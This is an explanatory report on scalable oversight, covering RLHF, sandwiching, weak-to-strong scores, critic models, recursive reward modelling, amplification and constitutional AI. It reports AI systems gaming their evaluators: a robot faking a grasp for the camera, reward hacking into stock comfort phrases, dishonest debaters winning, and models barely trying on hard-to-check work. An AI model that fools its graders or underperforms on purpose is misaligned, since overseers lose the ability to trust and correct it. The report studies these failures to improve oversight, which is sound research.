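# Scalable oversight by trial and error: using AI models to supervise stronger ones, and the risk of choosing a method that fails unseen

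## Supervising AI that is better than its supervisors

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their human supervisors, usually with the help of other AI models. Developers need it because they train AI systems partly on judgments of the systems' work, and those judgments are only useful if the judge can tell good work from bad. Most people can judge a summary of a news story, but few can judge a long statistical analysis, and perhaps nobody can judge work that no human expert could have produced.

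### From human verdicts to a training signal

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT are first trained to predict text, then trained further to act as assistants. A central part of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever received higher rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer to a question about insomnia is.

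In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues derived the reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. Their programs learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without access to the built-in score, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) illustrates the procedure with a simulated figure learning to do a backflip. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The program fits a reward function to the person's choices so far and practises against it, and the person then compares the pairs of clips where the program is least certain. The figure learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The result was more elegant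 than the flip the researchers got after spending two hours writing a reward by hand.

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is applied to language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network (usually adapted from the first) that reads a question and an answer and gives a single score. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human judgement enters only through the reward model, which can score far more answers than people could read.

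The scores have a definite meaning. In the standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also uses, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A leads by one point, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from choices. If 88 out of 100 raters pick A, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about two points higher.

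The formula doesn't account for whether A is correct. If A is a wrong answer that persuades 88 raters in 100, it gets the same two-point lead as a right answer that persuades as many, and reinforcement learning then produces more answers like it. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" for this sort of reason. It stands in for what people want, and a model can earn more of it while getting no better, or even worse, at doing what they want.

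OpenAI ran into a simple case in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera instead. This looked like a grasp to the evaluators, so they approved it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. They could do this only because they knew what a real grasp was and could find out that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

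### Checkable and uncheckable tasks

Reward can come from automatic checks as well as from human approval. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language, and a program passes or fails its tests. Training on such outcomes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of a model's later training, with verifiable rewards as the newest addition.

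On tasks like these, it matters much less that the model is better than its supervisors. Checking a proof, for example, takes less skill than finding it. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, even when they are far more capable than people), cites the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a dramatic example of what leading models can do in mathematics. Mathematicians who had failed to settle the question themselves could still check the argument line by line.

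Research plans and policy reports offer nothing comparable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls checkable tasks crisp and the rest fuzzy. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. A single project often includes both kinds, such as writing the code for an experiment (crisp) and deciding what the experiment shows (fuzzy).

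Fuzziness alone does little harm. People can say whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state the rule they use, and they give reliable feedback on ordinary writing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower group of fuzzy tasks, those on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that was thought to carry light waves. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A model trained in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists would have learned to say that the aether exists.

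If raters' mistakes were random, collecting more ratings would average them out. Mistakes that raters share persist however many ratings are collected, and training selects for outputs that raters wrongly approve. It makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, because those lower the model's reward, but it does not penalize the errors they miss. After enough training, most of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers do not catch, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that human approval on such tasks does not show that the work is correct.

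Present systems show signs of this, though the evidence is informal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. It adds that the models seem to barely try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. *Benchmarking real work*, another post from 2026, reports an anecdotal impression that models do worse on tasks that people have to grade by hand.

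### What scalable oversight means

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues. The paper treats the problem as a shortage of time for careful inspection. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend that long on every training attempt. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug would pass the quick check but fail a careful inspection. The paper proposed combining a few careful inspections with many quick checks, so that the robot could learn when to trust the quick ones.

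In that example, careful inspection gives the right answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how to supervise a system that may be better than people at most of what a task requires, with methods that stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. By then, models may know things their supervisors don't, or may be trying to mislead them, so more hours of inspection may not help. Bowman and colleagues expected any solution to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. This report uses "scalable oversight" in their sense.

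An *oversight algorithm*, or oversight method, is a fixed procedure that turns a model's output into a judgement or a reward. Plain RLHF is one example. In other methods, a second model criticises the answer before a person grades it, two models argue opposite sides, or an AI model does the grading alone. The *judge* is the person or model that gives the verdict the method uses.

Developers have a financial reason to use AI judges even where people could do the job. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers handing oversight to a cheaper AI system because even a good procedure for checking individual actions would be too expensive to apply to all of them. It also notes that a cheap judge is less accurate than expensive oversight and will typically be weaker than the system it oversees.

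Bowkis and colleagues see one other way to train a model on work that people judge badly, which is to train it on related tasks that people judge well and hope the skill carries over. For example, a model might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But checking whether the skill has carried over requires someone who can grade the hard task, so this approach still needs oversight unless a theory of how training generalises can replace that check.

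Developers choose and adjust oversight methods largely by *hill-climbing*, which means making a small change, measuring a score, keeping the change if the score went up, and repeating. Most progress in machine learning has come from the same method. Because people cannot grade the work that these methods are meant to oversee, researchers, broadly speaking, measure the score on questions whose answers they already know.

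### Irving's argument

Geoffrey Irving made the central argument on this subject in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast. Irving is cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which launched in 2026 as Sequent. Before that he was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and he has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He helped to establish RLHF early on and to develop the theory of oversight through debate between models, and he co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper. He has a stake in the question, since Resolution exists to do the theoretical work that he thinks the AI companies neglect.

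Irving describes the leading developers' plan for superintelligent systems, meaning those far better than people at nearly everything, as having three parts. The first is character training, which tries to give a model generally good dispositions. He says Anthropic relies on explanation and something like virtue ethics with a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. The second is scalable oversight, in which models supervise other models so that supervision keeps pace as the models grow stronger. The third is monitoring, in which developers watch the systems' behaviour and internal workings closely and correct bad behaviour when they find it.

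The three parts of the plan depend on each other, because once models supply much of the training signal, the character of the supervising model affects what its successor learns. Irving imagines developers who already have a perfectly aligned superintelligence and can send it back in time to supervise its own training. Today's algorithms might then work as they are. In reality, the weaker and less reliable model comes first and has to guide the stronger one. Irving thinks the plan could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

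He makes the argument in a few sentences near the end of the interview. The steps below include background he gives earlier.

1. People cannot reliably grade work that is well beyond human ability.
2. To train systems past that point, developers therefore need models that help to grade.
3. There are many possible oversight algorithms, and developers choose among them by hill-climbing on what works in experiments.
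4. Methods tuned in this way will carry capability a fair distance past human level.
5. Some of the methods that pass the experiments will align the resulting system, and some will not.
6. Experiments on systems below human level do not show which are which.

A developer could therefore adopt a method that produces a very capable system but fails to align it, and gives no warning of the failure. Here, a method is *sound* if it still rewards the intended behaviour when the supervised model is beyond human level, and *unsound* otherwise. The *wrong choice* means adopting an unsound method because it scored well in tests below that level. "The worry is that we've picked the wrong ones," Irving said. His interviewer, Tom Reed, added that we won't know, and Irving agreed.

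The third premise is partly a claim about current practice. Irving says that all the leading companies already do some version of this. He believes that since OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that began the current line of reasoning models, they have trained on models' critiques of their own work as well as on checkable answers, though he says he was not inside a company in those years and cannot be certain. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. They may both be right, because having a model grade its own answers is much looser than the structured protocols in the research literature, and companies do not document everything they do.

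Irving gives two reasons for the fourth premise. First, supervision gets harder past human level but remains possible for a while, because developers can let a model work briefly and then have people examine what it did at length. Second, a model that can do a month's worth of difficult software engineering must already plan and reason very well, so he expects its capabilities to keep improving. He acknowledges that others have the opposite intuition, that poor supervision would make capability stall too. If they are right, an unsound method would tend to produce a weak system, which developers would notice and fix, and the argument would lose much of its force.

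The fifth premise rests on the state of the theory. Researchers can write a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and test whether a given oversight method would provably work on it. Irving says no method that developers currently use passes even that test.

The sixth premise depends on what Irving calls a phase shift. All the evidence that training produces tolerably behaved models comes from models below human level in many respects, supervised by people who can mostly follow what they do. Irving thinks this could change suddenly as models pass human level. He and Dario Amodei were already disagreeing about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving reports that Amodei thought good behaviour would generalise if you trained a model on plenty of it and scaled the model up.

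Irving traced some of his distrust to Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and on those it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered factual questions decently but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed objected that a more capable model would surely apply what it had learned on questions to poems. Irving granted that generalisation may well improve as models do, but thought developers were counting on it too heavily.

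## How an oversight method is scored and improved

To improve an oversight method by hill-climbing, developers need a number that rises when the method gets better.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a team has people grade a model's answers to difficult exam questions, and a second model writes a criticism of each answer for the graders to read. The team tries this on 500 questions, checks the graders' verdicts against an answer key, and finds that they are right 70% of the time. The team then makes one change, perhaps telling the critic to quote the sentence it objects to, and runs the method again. If the graders are right 74% of the time, the team keeps the change and tries another. If they do worse, the team drops it. The team can do this without a theory of why the method works, and after a hundred rounds the method may look quite different from the original.

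Here the team scores the verdicts themselves. It could also use the verdicts as rewards, train a model on them, and score the trained model. Each turn would then be slower and more expensive, but the test would be closer to real use. A model in training gets many chances to find answers that graders wrongly approve, so a method can give accurate verdicts on ordinary answers and still work badly as a reward.

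The loop also keeps some changes that raised the score only by luck. On 500 fresh questions, chance alone can easily produce a four-point rise. Researchers usually guard against this by setting some questions aside and testing on them only at the end, though this doesn't help if the real work differs from all the questions.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that at OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found ways for the dishonest debater to win, fixed them, and quickly tested again, repeating this until she reached a flaw she could not fix. She could tell when a debater had won dishonestly because the right answers were available.

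Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, argued that oversight researchers first need a way to tell whether they are making progress. For example, people who grade a model's work could get help from written critiques or from a chat assistant they can question. Both are fairly easy to build, but researchers then have to find out which helps more. Leike wanted test tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot evaluate unaided, and that have a known right answer or some other means of evaluation. These criteria are hard to meet together because a real task that is too difficult for people to evaluate usually has no answer key.

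### Sandwiching

One way around this is to choose a task that is too hard for some people but not for everyone. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well. They may use any help from AI, but no help from the experts, not even what they have already written. The experts then mark the result.

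Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any doctor, along with much outdated research and amateur opinion. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They would be in roughly the same position as everyone will be with a system that knows more than any expert, except that doctors can check the advice they get.

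Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts then score it against a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers use those scores to revise the oversight method, and the non-experts start again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without expert scores to guide them. To do that, they need to know both how to make the model good and when it is good enough.

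Their 2022 experiment was a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with published answers in place of experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, weak by today's standards. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

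| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, with about the simplest oversight method available. They learned, for instance, to ask about each answer option in a new conversation, which exposed inconsistencies in the chatbot's responses.

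Two of the researchers' choices are reasons to discount the result a little. They recruited five people for each of the two sets of questions, then dropped one from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it made cases in which the model's help is useless harder to observe. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could see which of their strategies worked. Nobody will be able to do this for a task beyond human experts.

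The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the non-experts would have known when to stop, and the evidence it does provide isn't encouraging. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

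### Three scores

The percentages in the table are *judge accuracy*, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. This is the most natural score, but a method can do well on it without any real oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's trial on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A weak judge using OpenTrust would therefore have high accuracy, but would still accept every answer if the model began to lie.

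How good a method's judge accuracy looks also depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing a method with an unaided judge may be unfair, because the unaided judge often has less information. Many experiments therefore use *consultancy*, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Almost any method that presents both sides should beat this baseline.

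Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a score for a different kind of experiment, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and trains a stronger one. The procedure has three steps, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. This is the weak score.
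2. Have the small model label new examples, train a large model on those labels, and measure the large model's accuracy.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak score to the ceiling that the large model covers when it learns from the weak labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels 81%, and the ceiling is 90%, then

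$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}} = \frac{81 - 60}{90 - 60} = 0.7$$

A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

PGR divides by the gap between the weak model's score and the strong ceiling, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4% of 500 maths problems and the strong ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. The sampling error for a score in that range is about 1.6 points, which is enough to move the PGR by 0.2. (A repeat with 5,000 problems gave a similar pattern, with a slightly lower PGR.) If the weak model beats the ceiling, PGR is meaningless, because the gap is negative and a trained model that beat them both would get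 a negative score. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), for example, the weak model scored 89.4% on a test of moral judgement and the ceiling was 86.5%.

Even when the gap is wide, PGR doesn't show which errors remain. In the worked example, the trained model falls nine points short of the ceiling. Those nine points could be scattered mistakes, or they could all be cases where the weak supervisor rewards a particular kind of falsehood. The second possibility is far more worrying, but the PGR is 0.7 either way.

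Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed the third score, *agent score difference*, to measure how much better a method rewards a model for telling the truth than for lying. The researchers run the method twice on each question. In one run they tell the model to argue for the true answer, and in the other for a false one. Each time they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model argued for. The score is the difference between the logarithms:

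$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

If the judge gives a truthful model a probability of 0.8 and a lying model 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities equal 1, so the score is zero, which is correct for a method that rewards lies and truths equally.

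They tried it on 100 school maths problems with a small model as judge, using a variant of the score that has a maximum of 2. A judge with no help scored 1.24. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, depending on the set-up, so talking to a lone adviser made the judge much easier to mislead. Debate scored highest, at around 1.4, but its lead over the unaided judge was small compared with its lead over consultancy, the baseline that earlier studies had used.

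This score has limitations too. The lies come from a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and a future model with its own reasons to deceive might lie better or differently. Because the score is an average, it would hardly change if a coding assistant slipped in a single serious security hole, even though that hole might do more harm than a thousand small errors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases.

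All three scores depend on *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the judge. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches it. Calculating PGR requires ground truth to measure all three accuracies, and usually to train two of the three models. Calculating agent score difference requires it to identify which run was truthful.

Hill-climbing depends on ground-truth labels more than a single final test does, because it uses them at every step. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks. They also point out that no such labels will exist for tasks people cannot evaluate.

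Researchers working to make models more capable rarely face this problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the properties they aim for are generally easy to measure. But nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so alignment researchers rely on substitute measures, such as honesty tests or results on weaker models. Any flaw in a substitute affects every method that researchers tune against it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse once AI agents invent the measures as well as optimise for them.

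### What can replace ground truth

The most direct replacement is to spend more human time on each item. QuALITY does this, since a question that is hard to answer in five minutes is easy for someone who has read the whole story. A developer could let an oversight method grade a research report quickly, then pay several specialists to spend a week on the same report and see whether they agree with the grade. This extends ground truth to anything people can settle with enough effort, including much work that no ordinary grader could judge. But if the specialists share a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether, a method that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct.

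*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on how to scale human oversight to the amount of code and experiments that AI research agents produce. In practice, people could closely review only a sample, which might well contain none of the rare failures that matter most. Sandwiching also has a limit, as Leike (2024) observed in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because at some point nobody will know enough to provide better labels.

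A second option is to break the work into pieces that people or programs can check. A reviewer who cannot assess a whole safety report may still be able to rerun its code and confirm its calculations. If an oversight method passes reports whose calculations are wrong, the developer learns that the method is failing. The developer learns less from correct calculations, because some pieces will still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about the model a company wants to release.

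Combining the pieces is also difficult. Ten sound papers might each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all rest on the same untested assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. Every piece could pass its check while the overall conclusion was badly overconfident. Checking pieces helps as long as each is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

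Leike's favourite replacement in 2023 was to plant mistakes. Researchers take a real answer from a model and make a second version with a deliberate flaw. They show people one of the two versions at random, with or without help from the oversight method, and test whether those people can find the flaw. No expert has to grade the original, because the researchers only need to know that the altered version is worse.

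Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a detector might learn to spot edits rather than flaws. An assistant might also be good at guessing what sort of flaw an AI would plant. By 2024 Leike was proposing to train models to make the flaws as subtle and severe as possible, which makes the test harder. A good result still covers only the kinds of flaw that the people or models planting them thought of.

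The remaining option is to wait and see how the work turns out in use. Researchers can see whether code runs or crashes, and they can check a forecast for next year once that year is over. Where this works, it gives very good evidence, because the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. To get some of this evidence without waiting, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that researchers have the answer but it was not in the training data. These test cases are realistic and difficult, but they only cover problems that people have solved.

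Waiting for an oversight method to fail is a poor way to test it when the system can cause catastrophic harm, because the first clear sign of failure might be a catastrophe. Leike's example is whether an AI agent's actions harmed someone, which nobody wants to find out by letting the agent act and seeing whether anyone is hurt. Good results in use are also weaker evidence than they seem if a failure would take years to appear, or would appear only when the system had an opportunity it has not yet had. Bowkis and colleagues note that scientists usually correct mistakes through repeated attempts, and that this works best where hypotheses are easy to test.

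## Helping the judge with critiques, AI feedback and smaller questions

When a task is too hard for a judge, developers can have a model assist or replace the judge. Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this without a second model arguing the other side: trained critics, recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification, and AI feedback against written principles.

### Critics that point out errors

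A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. A person then uses the critique to grade the answer. The method assumes that people can recognise an error once the critic points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves.

Suppose a model writes a program that should let users open only files in the folder "/safedir". The program checks that the file's full path starts with "/safedir". A hurried reviewer may accept this because it reads like the requirement. A critic quotes the line and explains that files in "/safedir-private" would also pass, which the reviewer can confirm in a minute. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a flaw of this kind to illustrate CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model.

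OpenAI trained the critic largely on planted mistakes. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic with ordinary RLHF.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which lacked the special training, found many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring model errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

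OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because only the 24% figure comes from answers that CriticGPT had selected.

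The main drawback was that CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could make the critiques longer or shorter, but did not know what balance between real and invented problems would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

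They also never trained a coding model on the improved grades, which would have been expensive. They assumed that graders who catch more bugs would produce a better model, but noted that this might be false because critics can remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. Their programs were short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines.

### Recursive reward modelling

A critic's work can also become too hard to judge. To address this, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training assistants in a sequence in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first train an agent on tasks they can grade unaided. That agent then helps them grade a more capable agent, which helps them grade the next. Each round produces a reward model and an agent trained against it.

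One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training attempt would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at every level. Leike and colleagues explain what an assistant adds with an analogy from logic. A person can check whether a program $x$ gives the right output on one input $y$. Call that check $\varphi(x, y)$. What the person wants is a program that works on every input:

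$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

One agent proposes a program, an assistant looks for an input that breaks it, and the person only has to check that input. Adding more assistants makes it possible to handle harder problems, whose formulas alternate more times between "there is" and "for every". But if the assistant misses the input that breaks the program, the person approves a broken program.

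Something similar happens if the people designing the evaluation leave out part of the task. If no assistant checks a program's security, the agent that writes programs can sacrifice security without lowering its reward. Errors may also build up from one agent to the next, because each agent learns from grades that its predecessor helped to produce. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow or training could reduce them. People would also do less of each evaluation as the sequence went on, so they would have fewer chances to notice the errors.

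McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as only the first step of this process. They did not know when a second step would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work well for it.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification builds a training signal by splitting questions into smaller ones. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe, training repeats four steps:

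1. A person takes a question and asks smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

The improved model then answers the smaller questions for harder problems. To save the person's time, a second model learns from them how to split questions and combine answers, and does this for them in most cases. If everything goes well, the final model answers roughly as a very large team of copies of the person would.

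One of the paper's five test tasks uses a fixed shuffle of 64 items. Given an item's position $x$, the model has to say where it will be after the shuffle $\sigma$ has been applied some number of times. An even number of shuffles splits neatly in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)$$

The question of where an item will be after 12 shuffles splits into two smaller ones: where it will be after six, and where an item starting from there would be after another six. The model first learned to answer for two and three shuffles, which needed no help from copies of itself. It could then use those answers to learn four to seven, and so on up to 63.

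The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions and combine answers, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions. However, a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions usefully.

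The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% advantage would be enough for the model to learn from. The method also requires small errors to stay small, which is harder to achieve. If an answer depends on 32 pieces, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all 32 are right only about 72% of the time.

Suppose the file program from earlier now has 40 files and its developers have fixed the original check. One function checks the folder correctly, but a function in another file then adds a file name supplied by the user, and a carefully chosen name can lead back out of the folder. Neither function looks wrong when read alone, so a critic that reads one file at a time might well miss the problem.

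With decomposition, the reviewer starts from "Can a user open a file outside the folder?" and asks smaller questions:

- Where does the program open files?
- Does it check the path each time?
- Can the path change between the check and the opening?

A model can answer each of these questions by reading a few functions, and the answer to the last one reveals the hole. If the reviewer had asked only whether each function does what its description says, the model could have correctly answered "yes" every time and the overall verdict would still have been wrong. The reviewer can ask the right question only if they know enough about how such programs fail.

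OpenAI has tried decomposition on a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People graded each summary only against the text it was made from. Each training example would have been more than 50 times as expensive if they had read the whole book.

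For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as did some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

Some errors came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A grader at the next level would see the proposal in the lower-level summary and have no reason to question it. Small signs of growing love or resentment could also disappear, because each was too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Training on the upper levels did not help as hoped. A model trained only on the first part of each book did about as well as one trained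 on all of it. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors from the lower levels were compounding.

These mistakes are dated, because GPT-3 could read only around 1,500 words at a time and current models can read whole books. But they could return with any material too large to read at once, such as the records of thousands of AI agents working on one project.

### AI feedback against written principles

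In constitutional AI, people write principles and a model applies them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train an assistant without having people label which answers were harmful. They started with 16 short principles, about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model trained only to be helpful.

1. The model answers a prompt, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
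2. It criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. This happens four times.
3. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle.
5. These choices, together with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

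Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants of similar helpfulness that Anthropic had trained on human labels. It also hardly ever dodged a question, which the earlier assistants often did.

The method depends on the feedback model's ability to tell which answer a principle favours. Larger models did this better on 438 test comparisons, and the trend suggested that models somewhat larger than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter one would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Bai and colleagues say that for AI to supervise more powerful systems, the supervisor's ability has to keep up with theirs and the supervisor itself has to remain aligned.

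After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests or added stock comfort to most of its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This was reward hacking, in which the assistant produced more of these phrases because the reward model scored them well. People could spot the problem by reading the answers, but reading would not be enough to reveal a subtle error in a long technical argument.

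An AI judge also tends to repeat its mistakes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", the reverse of human feedback. Bai and colleagues found that using 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one. Varying the principle should reduce mistakes caused by a particular wording, but not those the feedback model makes under all 16.

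A model's written criticisms also may not be the reason its rewrites are better. The criticisms in step 2 were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism first worked almost as well.

### Grading with rubrics

More recent training methods often replace general principles with a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each rubric has seven to 20 criteria. An answer about urinary tract stones might gain five points for naming the most sensitive scan and lose one or two for a common mistake. A model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted result becomes the reward.

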